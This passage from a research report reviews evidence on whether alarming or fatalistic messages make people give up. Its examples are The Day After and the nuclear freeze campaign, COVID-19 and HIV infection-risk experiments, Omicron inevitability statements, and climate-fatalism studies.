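The freeze campaign fits the emphasis on hope. Sandman and Valenti thought it had drawn in millions of new activists in 1982 because a freeze looked achievable, and that by 1985 many of them no longer believed in it. Some moved to other causes and some stopped campaigning. By then the Senate had rejected the freeze and Reagan had won a second term. Fear alone cannot explain both the growth and the decline, since Caldicott gave much the same speech throughout, though audiences might have grown tired of it. The superpowers had also returned to arms talks by 1985,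 which could have reassured people as the test ban treaty did in 1963.

### The Day After and its audience

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. Missiles destroy Kansas City, radiation slowly kills many of the survivors, and the government is almost useless. The usual estimate is that about 100 million people watched it. The scriptwriter had drawn on Caldicott's book *Nuclear Madness*, and the director, Nicholas Meyer, wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

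The Day After did not tell viewers that nuclear war was inevitable, so it was not a despair message. But it offered no way to prevent one. David Gergen, the White House communications director, complained about this and predicted that many viewers would feel hopeless.

Freeze campaigners saw *The Day After* as a chance to recruit and, according to Overpeck, spent months preparing for it. They sent local groups kits for hosting parties to watch and discuss the film, and publicised telephone numbers for people who wanted to know how to help. Members of Physicians for Social Responsibility appeared on more than 150 television programmes around the time of the broadcast. One new group hoped to release "the power trapped behind people's psychic numbing and despair".

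Researchers carried out dozens of studies. The clearest result was that people thought more about nuclear war. A panel study by Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, *The Political Impact of Prime-Time Television*, found that this was especially true of less-educated viewers, who also became more worried. Viewers became gloomier about shelters, medical care, food supplies and the prospects of rebuilding the country. People who had read about nuclear war in newspapers or discussed it also thought about it more. According to Fiske, the extra attention faded after several weeks.

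The film hardly changed views on policy. On the evening of the broadcast, Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random national samples of Americans, some before the film and some after it. They found no change in opinions on armaments or nuclear war. The only surprise was that support for Reagan rose. This may have been partly because the secretary of state, George Shultz, appeared on ABC straight after the film and said that preventing such a war was the whole purpose of American policy. The administration thus offered frightened viewers its own remedy, as the government had in the 1940s. The rise in support was probably small or brief, because Fiske's review found no change in trust in leaders' handling of war and peace.

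Fiske found no effect of *The Day After* on policy views in study after study, whether researchers questioned national samples or classrooms, minutes or months later. In 1970, a film about the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had similarly made viewers more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war without changing their policy views. Support for the freeze also could not rise much, since 77 per cent of Americans already supported a mutual freeze before *The Day After* was shown.

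### Less confident but readier to act

The findings on efficacy matter more for despair, and they conflict. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed households two weeks before the broadcast and questioned the same people again afterwards. In the second survey, respondents felt less able to do anything about nuclear war, less confident of surviving one and less keen to survive it. Their feelings about it had also become more passive. Many of these changes also appeared among people who had not watched, so the publicity must have played a part.

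Yet the same respondents were more likely to say they intended to act against nuclear war, and the increase was greatest among those who had seen the film. Witte's model would have predicted avoidance. One explanation is that people were thinking about nuclear war and campaigners were offering them easy things to do. Another is that people can doubt their own influence and still feel they ought to try.

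The drop in efficacy is uncertain. Fiske, drawing on papers by Schofield and Pavelchak along with other studies, listed political efficacy among the things the film had not affected. Most studies of the film may have been too crude to detect a small drop, or the drop may have been specific to one survey.

A dissertation at the University of Connecticut, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effect from watching the film. It also found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch, which could have biased any survey that simply compared viewers with non-viewers.

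The dissertation also included one of the few experiments on nuclear activism. Participants received a message designed to frighten them, to raise their sense of efficacy or to inform them. Fear increased activism among women and decreased it among men. If the difference is real, averaging the sexes together would have hidden two opposite effects. But researchers who split their results by sex will sometimes find such a difference by chance, so the experiment needs to be repeated before anyone designs a campaign around it.

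Viewers took only modest action after the film. ABC received about 1,000 calls, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and most were favourable. The White House switchboard needed a day to tally its calls, but there was no flood of protest to the government or the press. Many people rang an antinuclear telephone number or contacted Physicians for Social Responsibility, mainly to ask for information. In Lawrence, Kansas, where the film is set, more than 500 people attended a candlelight vigil. Nobody seems to have tracked how many of the people who contacted antinuclear groups became activists.

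The predicted wave of despair did not come either. Telephone hotlines for distraught viewers stayed mostly quiet. *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film* (1986), a survey of parents taken the following night, found that the film had not upset children very much, although older children were more upset than younger ones. If the numbing theory were right and millions of people had been suppressing terror, two hours of nuclear war on television should have released more of it. A defender of the theory could reply that the film did not overcome viewers' numbness. The film was also milder than many had feared, and its makers had given audiences weeks of warning.

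### The film's effect on Reagan

A message that reaches a president directly could change policy without any change in public opinion, so the polls, the referenda and the size of the freeze movement may not matter. Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After* at Camp David on 10 October 1983, almost six weeks before the broadcast. His *Diary Entry* (1983) calls the film "very effective" and records that it "left me greatly depressed".

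Reagan's depression did not lead to fatalism. In the rest of the entry, which Gizmodo Australia reprints, he concluded that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent & to see there is never a nuclear war". A president has unusually good reason to believe he can help prevent nuclear war, and Reagan already had a remedy. He had given Caldicott the same answer in person. By her hostile account, he agreed that preventing nuclear war was the aim but proposed to do it by building more bombs, and had no interest in hearing about the medical effects.

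Historians disagree about whether the film changed what Reagan did. Craig argues in *The Day After* (2023) that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal" in Reagan's rhetoric and policy. Beth Fischer made the fullest case for this in *The Reagan Reversal* (1997). According to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*, Fischer dates Reagan's softer line to January 1984 and attributes it to a growing fear that confrontation could get out of control. The film was one of three events behind that fear. Another was the Soviet downing of a Korean airliner in September, which showed how a series of human errors might end in disaster.

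Overpeck is more sceptical and finds "no immediately noticeable impact" on Reagan's foreign policy. After seeing the film, Reagan still deployed new missiles in Europe and wanted faster work on the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned missile shield. He also may never have reversed course, and may simply have accepted the concessions that Mikhail Gorbachev offered after coming to power in Moscow in 1985.

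The diary is good evidence that the film affected Reagan's mood, but not that it changed any of his decisions. Other events that autumn were also adding to his fear of nuclear war. At most, the film seems to have strengthened that fear, which may have made him more willing to negotiate.

The freeze campaign may have influenced White House policy even though its resolution failed and many of its members had stopped campaigning. The historian Lawrence Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* draws on his interviews with officials from the Reagan years and concludes that they had listened to critics of the arms race. George Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, had claimed the opposite in 1992: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd".

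## Experiments on infection risk, from HIV to COVID-19

Infectious disease is easier to study than nuclear war, because researchers cannot randomly assign people to a greater or smaller threat of nuclear war. Experts often publish a range of estimates of how contagious a virus is, so researchers can give different people different figures from that range without lying to anyone. People can also act on their own against infection, such as by washing their hands or staying at home, so researchers can ask whether they still take these precautions when the danger looks greater.

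In March 2020, a group of economists ran a similar experiment on COVID-19. People who came to believe the virus was more infectious were slightly less willing to take precautions, which the economists called the *fatalism effect*. If the effect is real and general, alarming messages could do some of the harm that people expect from despairing ones by making the danger look bigger.

### Telling people two or five

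Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, recruited 3,610 people in the United States and Britain through an online panel, days after Britain went into lockdown. They told one group that, according to studies, a person with the virus infects two others on average. They told another group that the figure was five. Both figures fell within the range of published estimates at the time, which ran from one to six. A control group received no message.

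Everyone then rated how likely they were to take three precautions, both over the next seven days and in two months' time if the outbreak was still going on:

| Precaution | Willing, if told two | Difference if told five, next seven days | Difference if told five, in two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid people at high risk | 93–94% | −2.3 points | −2.6 points |
| Wash hands often | 98% | −0.6 points (not significant) | −1.3 points |
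| Work from home | 47% | −2.8 points (not significant) | −1.9 points (not significant) |

The differences are small. Out of a thousand people told the lower figure, two, about 932 would avoid high-risk people in the coming week, compared with about 909 out of a thousand told the higher figure, five. But most people would have expected the higher figure to make people more careful. The result for working from home is hard to interpret because many people had jobs they could not do at home.

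Akesson and colleagues also estimated how much willingness changes with each extra infection that people believe an infected person causes. They used the random message as an instrument, meaning something that shifts a belief by chance, because people who think the virus very infectious also differ from other people in education and in the news they follow. People told that an infected person infects five others later estimated about 26, on average, and people told two estimated about 21. Dividing the 2.3-point drop in willingness to avoid high-risk people by this gap of five gives a drop of just under half a point per extra infection. The same calculation for handwashing in two months' time gives a drop of about a quarter of a point.

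The division is valid only if the message changed willingness through beliefs about infectiousness alone. Both groups saw nearly identical messages, so both had the same reminder of the pandemic. But people given the higher figure, five, also became less optimistic about their own future. Akesson and colleagues took this as a sign that these people had understood the message. It could also mean that the higher figure made them gloomy, and that gloomy people promise to do less in general.

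The averages of 21 and 26 are far above the two or five that the researchers had told people, and about half of those who got a message still gave a number above six. The control group thought that an infected person infects about 29 others, so both messages lowered people's estimates. Even the people told five had received reassuring news, though less reassuring than the people told two. The experiment therefore compares a large correction of an exaggerated belief with a small one. It does not show what happens when an expert tells people that things are worse than they thought, as people who issue despair messages usually do.

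The answers were also close to the ceiling. Of the people given the figure of two, 98 per cent said they would wash their hands often, so a higher figure could raise that share by at most two points but could lower it by much more. The researchers also combined "likely" and "extremely likely" into one answer, which would hide any shift between them. The experiment could therefore detect people giving up more easily than people becoming more careful.

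Akesson and colleagues measured only what people said they would do. They argued that any exaggeration should affect both groups equally, which is reasonable, but a small change in stated intentions may not change behaviour. They estimated that if Americans believed, on average, that each infected person infects eight fewer others, extra handwashing alone would save lives worth at least $3.7 billion, assuming people washed their hands as they said they would.

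The researchers also did not set out mainly to test for fatalism. They chose the number of participants to detect a change in beliefs. Akesson's *Beliefs and behaviors about COVID-19* (2020), the trial's public registration, lists the precautions as secondary outcomes and dates from a month after the data came in. Three of the six comparisons in the table were statistically significant at the usual threshold, but all six point the same way. The results also barely changed when the researchers dropped people who had rushed through the survey or had guessed that each person infects a hundred others.

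### When greater danger makes care less useful

A person can respond to danger in this way without being irrational, or even frightened. Suppose that someone who avoids their friends still has a chance *p* of catching the virus, for instance while buying food, and that seeing friends carries a separate chance *q*. Infection from a friend matters only if the person has not caught the virus elsewhere, which has a probability of 1 − *p*. Avoiding friends therefore lowers the total chance of infection by *q*(1 − *p*), from *p* + *q*(1 − *p*) to *p*.

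When people come to think a virus more infectious, they raise their estimates of both *p* and *q*. A higher *q* makes care more useful, because friends are more dangerous. A higher *p* makes it less useful, because the person will probably catch the virus anyway. Some made-up numbers show how the balance can tip:

| How infectious the virus seems | *p* | *q* | Chance of infection with care | Chance without care | What care gains |
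|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10% | 28% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 |
| Very | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 51% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Extremely | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 76% | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

As a virus becomes more infectious, caution at first lowers a person's risk by more, and then by less. Someone who misses their friends might stay in only if doing so cuts their risk by at least 20 percentage points. They would go out if the virus seemed mildly infectious, stay in if it seemed very infectious, and go out if it seemed extremely infectious.

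Akesson and colleagues worked out when believing that the virus is more infectious lowers the value of taking care. If *p*′ and *q*′ are the rates at which *p* and *q* rise as the virus seems more infectious, the value of care changes at the rate *q*′(1 − *p*) − *p*′*q*, which is negative whenever *p* + (*p*′/*q*′)*q* is greater than 1. If both chances rise equally fast, the condition becomes *p* + *q* > 1, and fatalism is possible only for someone who thinks a careless person has at least a 75 per cent chance of infection. (The minimum occurs when *p* and *q* are both 0.5.) If the unavoidable risk rises twice as fast as the avoidable one, a 50 per cent chance can be enough, and if it rises four times as fast, 25 per cent can be.

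In this model, people give up when too large a share of the danger would remain after they had done what they could. A more severe illness, however, always favours care, because it makes every percentage point of risk matter more and leaves *p* and *q* unchanged. In Witte's extended parallel process model, by contrast, severity and likelihood both add to a threat that can overwhelm people.

Akesson and colleagues also suggested that people might have lost faith in what everyone could achieve together. In a standard model of an epidemic, if each person infects *R* others, the largest share of the population infected at any one time is 1 − (1 + ln *R*)/*R*. Cutting *R* by 0.1 lowers that peak by nearly two percentage points if *R* starts at 2, but by only about a twentieth of a point if it starts at 26. Even without knowing the formula, someone who thinks a virus is spreading very fast may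 well sense that slightly fewer contacts will not slow it. This explanation is closer to the situation of someone deciding whether to join a campaign, whose own effort matters only as part of a larger one.

Under the *q*(1 − *p*) model, people who already think infection very likely should become fatalistic when the danger seems to grow, while people who think it unlikely should become more careful. Akesson and colleagues could test this because they had asked half of their participants for an estimate before showing them the message. The estimated effect was negative in every group except for handwashing among people with the highest initial estimates, where fatalism should be most likely under the model. None of these results was significant, because the groups were small. A defender of the model could also reply that most participants were probably past the tipping point already, since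 the average guess was 28 infections per person. Still, the experiment produced an average effect without the pattern that would have supported the model's explanation for it.

### Fatalism about HIV in Malawi

The economist Jason Kerwin had looked for that pattern in 2012 in the Zomba district of southern Malawi. People there greatly overestimated how easily HIV spreads. Nearly half thought that having unprotected sex once with an infected partner was certain to pass on the virus, although the average risk is about one in a thousand. One school textbook mentioned transmission only in a story about a young woman who caught HIV the first time she had sex.

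Kerwin (2022) explains in *Scared Straight or Scared to Death?* that such a belief can make people reckless. Someone who has already had unprotected sex several times, or expects a condom to break one day, may conclude that they have HIV or are bound to get it, so one more exposure adds very little risk. For a person who cannot avoid four exposures to the virus, a fifth adds about 8 percentage points to the total risk if each exposure carries a 20 per cent chance of infection, but only about 3 if each carries a 50 per cent chance.

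To test this, Kerwin had interviewers in half of 70 villages reassure adults that someone with an infected partner has about a 10 per cent chance of catching HIV in a year of regular unprotected sex. People who weigh risks in the ordinary way should then have more sex, while fatalists should have less, because they would learn that they were not doomed and still had reason to be careful. The interviewers first surveyed 1,503 people, and one to four months later they asked 1,292 of them about their sexual activity in the previous week.

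The information cut people's estimates of the risk from a single act by nearly 40 percentage points. Sexual activity then rose by about 11 per cent on average, but it fell by 49 per cent among the tenth of people who had held the highest estimates of risk. On average, people in Malawi therefore took more risks when they thought the risks were smaller, which goes against the fatalism effect. Only the small group with the highest estimates behaved as fatalists would.

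Some of Kerwin's other results support this interpretation of that group. The fall was much larger among those who had been more sexually active before the experiment and so had more past exposures to worry about. People in the group also became about 25 percentage points more likely to report that they had taken an HIV test, which makes sense if they had stopped assuming they knew their HIV status. An earlier version of the paper (Kerwin, 2018) offered further support by reporting stronger fatalism among people who thought they might have HIV, but in the 2022 version that difference could easily be due to chance.

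The group contained only 112 people, and part of its result comes from an unexpected change among members who did not receive the information. Members in the villages that received it went from having sex 1.7 times a week to 0.9 times, while those in the other villages went from 1.9 to 2.6 times. That rise accounts for nearly half of the gap between the two sets of villages. Kerwin considers the rise consistent with fatalism, but nothing in the experiment caused it, and a few unusual people could shift the average in a group this small.

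Kerwin sorted people by a risk score, which he calculated by multiplying each person's estimate of the chance of infection from one sex act with an infected partner by their estimate of the share of attractive local people who had HIV. The fatalistic pattern depended on how common people thought HIV was, although the interviewers had given information about how easily it spreads. Kerwin had used the same score and main outcome in a working paper before the experiment, so he probably did not choose them to suit the results. But he did not register the trial (*Testing for Fatalism*, 2020) until eight years after the fieldwork.

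People also became fatalistic at a higher perceived risk, and more suddenly, than the model predicts. With four unavoidable exposures, the tipping point should be a perceived risk of about 22 per cent per exposure, but in the data it was above 80 per cent. Kerwin suspects that people use a rule of thumb instead of multiplying probabilities, assuming they are safe up to some level of exposure and certain to be infected beyond it.

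Other experiments on HIV give the idea mixed support. Kerwin cites a study by Erick Gong in which people who had expected to test positive took fewer sexual risks after learning they were negative, as fatalists would be expected to. But in *Learning from Others' HIV Testing*, also from rural Malawi, people lowered their estimates of AIDS deaths as their neighbours learned their own test results, and HIV-negative people then used condoms less, as people ordinarily do when a danger seems smaller.

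A result can also look like fatalism when it has another cause. *Mortality Risk Information, Survival Expectations and Sexual Behaviors* describes an experiment in which researchers gave Malawians aged 45 and over accurate information about death rates, because many were too pessimistic about their own survival. A year later these people were taking fewer sexual risks, mainly because they now expected people with HIV to live longer, which made potential partners seem more dangerous. The change could easily be mistaken for an effect of greater hope about their own survival.

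The clearest success came from information that left people with a better option. Pascaline Dupas, in *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information?* (2011), told Kenyan teenagers how the risk of HIV varied with the age of their partner, and teenage pregnancies fell by 28 per cent. The teenagers could lower their risk by avoiding the riskier partners, without giving up sex. The study also measured pregnancy, which is harder to misreport than how often someone had sex in the last week.

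### An essay on an unstoppable virus

Unlike these researchers, the psychologists Hayes and Clerk (2021), in *Fatalism in the Early Days of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, told some participants that precautions were useless. On 27 March 2020, while Akesson and colleagues were collecting their data, they randomly assigned Americans to read a despairing opinion piece, a hopeful one or nothing. Hayes and Clerk analysed the answers of 851 participants.

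Both pieces opened with the same paragraph about an invisible killer that had already taken more than 25,000 lives. In the despairing version, the writer then said that distancing was only a stopgap, a vaccine was 18 to 24 months away, and the virus was unstoppable, so it would be better to let it run its course. In the hopeful version, the writer gave the same timeline for a vaccine but said distancing had worked in China and South Korea.

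The despairing piece made readers slightly more fatalistic than people who had read nothing (*d* = 0.17), and the hopeful piece made them slightly less so (−0.22). Readers of the despairing piece supported distancing and lockdowns just as much as people who had read nothing (0.00), even though its writer had argued that distancing would fail and do more harm than good. Readers of the hopeful piece supported these measures a little more (0.21). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.2, so it probably did not miss a large drop in support, though it could have missed a small one.

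Hayes and Clerk think that some readers became fatalistic and gave up on distancing, while others resented the advice to give up and supported distancing more strongly, so the two reactions cancelled out. This is possible, but the evidence is thin. They estimated that the fatalism caused by the despairing piece reduced support by 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, with a margin of error that just includes zero. They also looked for a personality trait that would predict who resisted and found none.

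More fatalistic people supported distancing much less (a correlation of −0.78), but part of this correlation arises because the questionnaires overlap. People scored as less fatalistic if they agreed that staying home "can make all the difference", and as more supportive if they planned to stay isolated. Anyone who believed in staying home would therefore tend to score low on fatalism and high on support, whether or not fatalism affects behaviour.

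The despairing piece also had no overall effect on anxiety, fear or depression. The hopeful one made people feel more insecure, perhaps because it reminded them that they could still infect others or avoid infection.

Readers might take an epidemiologist more seriously than an opinion piece, and hearing the same message every day for months could affect them more than reading it once. Even so, the experiment found no sign that a despairing message reduced support for action below what people would have felt anyway. But the hopeful article did better than the despairing one on support for distancing, so someone who writes a despairing article instead of a hopeful one gives up the chance to win that extra support.

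### Officials who said nearly everyone would be infected

In January 2022, when the Omicron variant was infecting nearly a million Americans a day, senior US officials told the public that infection was close to inevitable. On 11 January Janet Woodcock, the acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, told senators that "most people are going to get covid", according to KFF Health News' *A Dire Forecast From Health Officials* (2022). The same day Anthony Fauci, President Biden's chief medical adviser, said that Omicron would "find just about everybody".

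Neither official was telling people to give up. Fauci made his remark in CSIS's *Fireside Chat with Dr. Anthony Fauci* (2022), where he went on to say that most vaccinated and boosted people would stay out of hospital, and that unvaccinated people were 17 times as likely to end up there and 20 times as likely to die. The next day, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fauci Reiterates Omicron Will Infect Most* (2022), he repeated that nearly everyone would be exposed, but said that vaccinated and boosted people had very little chance of getting sick. Woodcock wanted the country to concentrate on limiting the damage from so many infections.

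In the model's terms, they were saying that *p* was now close to 1 for infection but not for serious illness. Someone who accepted this had a strong reason to get a booster but less reason to avoid friends, except perhaps to delay infection until hospitals were less crowded. But someone who saw just a headline could have missed the part about vaccines and learned only that they would catch the virus.

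Much of the public had reached the same conclusion. In *Omicron Inevitability?*, a Canadian poll published by the Angus Reid Institute on 13 January 2022, 55 per cent of respondents expected to catch Omicron whatever precautions they took. That month KFF, an American health policy organisation, found that 77 per cent of US adults thought most people in the country would eventually catch COVID-19. *Tracking wellbeing outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that the share of Australians who expected to catch it within six months rose from 40 per cent in October 2021 to 80 per cent in January 2022. The spread of Omicron explains most of this better than anything officials said, and the Canadian pollsters had probably done most of their interviews before Fauci and Woodcock spoke.

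Canadians who felt resigned to infection were more likely to oppose restrictions, but the association was weak. According to Midwestern Newspapers' *Majority of Canadians believe they'll contract COVID, regardless of precautions*, those who thought they could not avoid Omicron were evenly split, 48 per cent to 48 per cent, on whether to end all public health measures. About two in five of all respondents wanted to end them, which implies that roughly three in ten of the rest did. Some people may have turned against the restrictions because they thought infection was inevitable, while others may have found that belief convenient because they were already tired of the restrictions.

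In the United States, precautions mostly held steady or increased as more people came to expect infection, which suggests that the expectation did not make people give up in large numbers. Langer Research Associates' *COVID-19 Survey Summary* (2022), which covers surveys released in the week of Fauci's remark, reports that mask wearing, distancing and self-quarantine had reached their highest levels since the previous spring, and that more people had had boosters. Gallup found that mask wearing was unchanged at about seven in ten adults, and that fewer people were eating in restaurants than in December. People who worried about catching the virus were much less likely to eat out than people who did not.

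These surveys are evidence against mass fatalism, but they cannot rule out a small effect. A surge of infections gives people reason to be careful, and they might have been even more careful without the talk of inevitability. Nobody seems to have tested experimentally how Fauci's or Woodcock's statements affected people.

The most closely related experiments took place in Vietnam in March 2022. In *Before Omicron's Arrival*, Duong, Sun and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments, each with 303 university students, who read news stories about the Omicron variant. All the stories described Omicron as highly contagious. Some students read that it would probably cause only minor illness, and others that it would probably put people in hospital and kill some of them. In one experiment the stories ended with advice to wash hands with soap, and in the other with advice to get tested after travelling,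 visiting crowded places or meeting an infected person.

Students who read the more severe stories felt more fear, anxiety and anger. Those who felt more fear were more inclined to get tested and to share the story, but fear was not linked overall to whether they planned to wash their hands. They already scored 6.4 out of 7 on handwashing, so fear could hardly have raised the score. The researchers randomised the stories but not the fear, so the link between fear and intentions is a correlation. The frightened students may have been more inclined to get tested anyway.

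The results fit the model's prediction that a more severe illness makes people more careful, even if they think it spreads very easily. The students responded to the warnings even though about two-thirds of them had already had COVID-19. But the experiments did not test the fatalism effect, because no student read that Omicron was less contagious. Testing is also a poor measure of fatalism about infection, because a test does not prevent infection and people who expect to catch the virus have more reason to take one.

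### Has anyone replicated the fatalism effect?

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the two figures for infectiousness, although Akesson and colleagues wrote that their finding "stands in need of replication". Other researchers have cited the finding as if it were better established than it is. *The role of collectivism, liberty, COVID fatigue, and fatalism in public support*, a 2024 paper on China's zero-COVID policy, cites it alongside Hayes and Clerk as evidence that fatalistic beliefs go with weaker precautions. Both studies found this, but Hayes and Clerk also found that a message designed to spread fatalism did not change support for precautions.

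Kerwin's study is the closest to independent confirmation. It supports the idea that people who think they are doomed take more risks, but contradicts the claim that greater danger makes people in general less careful. Both results may be right if the British and American participants of March 2020 resembled the most frightened tenth of Kerwin's participants. They certainly held extreme beliefs about the virus. But most also said they would wash their hands and avoid vulnerable people, which suggests they didn't think precautions were pointless.

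Fear and fatalism do not reliably go together either, so an audience's fear is a poor guide to whether it has given up. *Negative Affect, Fatalism, and Perceived Institutional Betrayal* reports that people who were more afraid of COVID-19 were also more fatalistic in Switzerland, but not in Israel. Hayes and Clerk found almost no link in the United States.

The evidence for an average fatalism effect is still a change of one to three percentage points in answers to one online survey. A better test would raise people's estimates of the danger and measure a precaution that many of them were not yet taking. It would also ask each person how likely they thought they were to be infected if they took the precaution and if they didn't. According to the trial's registration, Akesson and colleagues asked people for their chance of catching COVID-19 by the end of August 2020, but that single estimate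 doesn't show how much of the risk people thought they could avoid.

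## Experiments that tell readers it is too late to stop climate change

People who read Hayes and Clerk's essay on an unstoppable virus could still stay at home, even if they doubted that distancing would stop the epidemic. Climate change is more like nuclear war, because nobody can prevent it alone. If telling people it is too late makes them give up, experiments on climate change should be a good place to see that effect.

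Few researchers have tested how people respond when told that it is too late to stop climate change. In some experiments on climate fatalism, researchers told participants only that the damage would be terrible, and in others only that one household's efforts hardly count. A person could accept either message and still expect governments to limit the damage. Only one of the experiments below included a clear statement that nothing anyone did would help.

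### A beekeeper's story with three endings

*Optimistic vs. Pessimistic Endings in Climate Change Appeals*, a 2020 paper by Morris, Chrysochou and colleagues, compared different endings to a story about a 26-year-old beekeeper in North Carolina whose bees were struggling as the seasons changed. In two smaller experiments, a gloomy ending made Americans rate climate change as a slightly greater risk than a cheerful ending did. The third experiment added a fatalistic ending and used a nationally representative sample of 1,115 Americans.

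The pessimistic and fatalistic endings are nearly matched, except that the first conveys alarm and the second despair. In both, the beekeeper warned that without honeybees the food supply would last about four years. In the pessimistic version, the beekeeper then predicted big trouble "if we continue on the road we are on". In the fatalistic version, the beekeeper said "it's just too late to turn things around", whatever people did about climate change.

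| Ending | What it implied about action | How positive it seemed (average rating) | Emotional intensity (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Young beekeepers will do something about climate change | 4.52 | 3.22 |
| Pessimistic | Disaster will follow unless people act | 3.36 | 3.69 |
| Fatalistic | Nothing people do will help | 2.98 | 3.74 |

Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I believe my actions have an influence on climate change" on a scale from 1 to 4. The average was 2.91, and the three groups did not differ significantly. Judging from the published statistics, no two groups differed by more than about 0.05 points. With around 370 people in each group, the experiment would probably have detected a difference of 0.2 points but could easily have missed one of 0.1.

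The researchers did not report whether readers accepted that it was too late, so this result does not show that people can accept it and still believe in their own influence. The ratings in the table suggest that many readers did not pay much attention to the message. They found the fatalistic ending only a little gloomier than the pessimistic one, and people in both earlier experiments had rated the pessimistic ending gloomier than these readers rated the fatalistic one. Some readers may also have doubted that a lack of bees would make the world collapse in four years. The experiment had no group that read nothing, and it measured belief in personal influence, not action or policy support.

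Morris and colleagues nonetheless concluded that gloomy endings strengthen people's belief that their own behaviour matters, even when the message is fatalistic. Reynolds (2020) reported a similar conclusion to general readers in *Climate change appeals may be more effective when they're pessimistic*. The conclusion rests on an indirect effect. People found the story about half a point more intense with the two gloomy endings than with the optimistic one, and those who found it one point more intense also scored about 0.22 points higher on belief in their own influence. Multiplying these figures gives a gain of roughly 0.1 points. After adjusting for age, gender and general self-confidence, the researchers estimated the gain at 0.10 for the fatalistic ending and 0.09 for the pessimistic one.

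The first step is sound because the researchers assigned the endings at random, but they did not randomize emotional intensity. People who already care about climate change probably find a story about dying bees more moving, and they probably also think their own actions matter. If that explains the link, making a story more intense would not change anyone's belief or produce the gain of 0.1.

If the link is causal, something else must have cancelled the gain, since belief in personal influence did not rise overall. In the fatalistic ending, the claim that action is useless could easily have done so. But belief did not rise with the pessimistic ending either, and that ending made no such claim, which makes it more likely that there was never a gain to cancel. Either way, anyone choosing between the endings needs to know their overall effect, and the direct comparison found none.

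### A gloomy introduction to the Inflation Reduction Act

In an experiment published in 2024, researchers asked a nationally representative sample of 1,760 Americans whether they supported the climate provisions of the Inflation Reduction Act, a law from August 2022 that included $369 billion to fight climate change. Some participants first read an introduction that the researchers described as fatalistic. Independents who read it supported the law less, but the researchers reported no such drop among Democrats or Republicans.

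The introduction was frightening but not very fatalistic. It presented climate change as the defining crisis of the age, moving faster than people had feared and perhaps soon too fast for them to adapt. It listed consequences including hunger, conflict and terrorism, and ended with a mass extinction caused by humans. It never told readers that it was too late. They then read a description of the law that said its provisions could help the United States cut emissions by 40 per cent from their 2005 level by the end of the decade. Under this report's definitions, this is an alarm message followed by a remedy.

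If the drop among Independents is real, it therefore needs an explanation other than their being told that nothing works. Rebates for heat pumps and electric cars may seem too weak after a paragraph about mass extinction, as handwashing may seem too weak against a very infectious virus. Other readers may have disliked the tone and supported the law less as a result.

A result in one subgroup is weak evidence. Even if the introduction had no effect on anyone, separate tests on Democrats, Republicans and Independents would produce at least one "significant" result about 14 per cent of the time. A significant drop in only one group does not prove that the groups reacted differently. Showing that would require comparing them directly. The researchers also left out one of their five questions about the law because its double negative had probably confused people. That was reasonable, but the question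 asked whether the law did too little about the threat of climate change, and readers who found the law weak would have said that it did.

Independents may be easier to sway because they have no party position on the law to follow. They also supported the law less when they learned that Democrats were behind it, although Republicans did too. The finding deserves another experiment, preferably with an introduction that actually says the law cannot work.

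### Forecasts of 1.5 to 4 degrees in Spain

Researchers in Spain tested whether a worse forecast changes support for climate policy (Rodon, Guinjoan and Estruch-Garcia, 2026, *The limits of alarm*). In April 2024, they showed each of 3,019 people a graph of one of six projections of global temperatures up to 2100. The mildest was about 1.5 degrees of warming above pre-industrial levels, with 15 per cent more extreme weather. The worst was about 4 degrees, with 200 per cent more extreme weather and "irreversible catastrophic effects" on the economy and people's health.

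Each participant then rated, from 0 to 10, whether the state should pay for two of three policies: renewable energy plants, electric car subsidies and energy-saving renovations. They also rated their willingness to pay higher taxes for these policies. Neither rating differed significantly between the six projections. Willingness to pay was slightly higher for the mildest and the worst projections than for those in between, but chance could explain that. Participants on the left and the right responded similarly.

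In 2025 the same researchers surveyed 3,997 people, keeping the forecast at 2.5 degrees of warming but varying the kind of disaster it would bring. They mentioned recent examples in Spain to make the threat less abstract. Warnings of torrential rain, floods and heatwaves made no significant difference to support for renewable energy or for taxes to fund it. Warnings of wildfires and droughts had some effect, but in opposite directions, which suggests chance more than a general response to danger.

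Support was no higher or lower among people who saw a forecast of 4 degrees than among those who saw 1.5. This is evidence against both the hope that a worse forecast will persuade people and the fear that it will make them give up. But the experiment could have missed an effect as small as the fatalism effect that Akesson and colleagues reported. Only about 330 people answered about each policy in each scenario, so comparing two scenarios could easily miss a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

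Even the worst projection was an alarm message. The researchers described what "could" happen, then asked whether people would pay taxes to promote the policy and "avoid the climate scenario described". Participants who had just seen the 4-degree projection thus learned from the question that the country could still do something about it. Rodon and colleagues also suspect that 2100 seemed too far away for the forecasts to provoke much emotion.

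People seem to respond more to information about how to address climate change than to information about its effects. In surveys of 40,000 people in 20 countries, videos that explained how climate policies work increased support for them, while videos that only described the effects of climate change did not.

### Telling people that their own efforts are useless

Some psychologists have directly tried to weaken people's belief that action can help, though usually action by one person rather than by everyone. In *Climate Change Helplessness and the (De)moralization of Individual Energy Behavior*, Salomon, Preston and Tannenbaum (2017) gave 436 Americans a short science article. Half read that saving energy at home was easy and greatly reduced their personal emissions. The others read that it was difficult and made almost no difference to global emissions.

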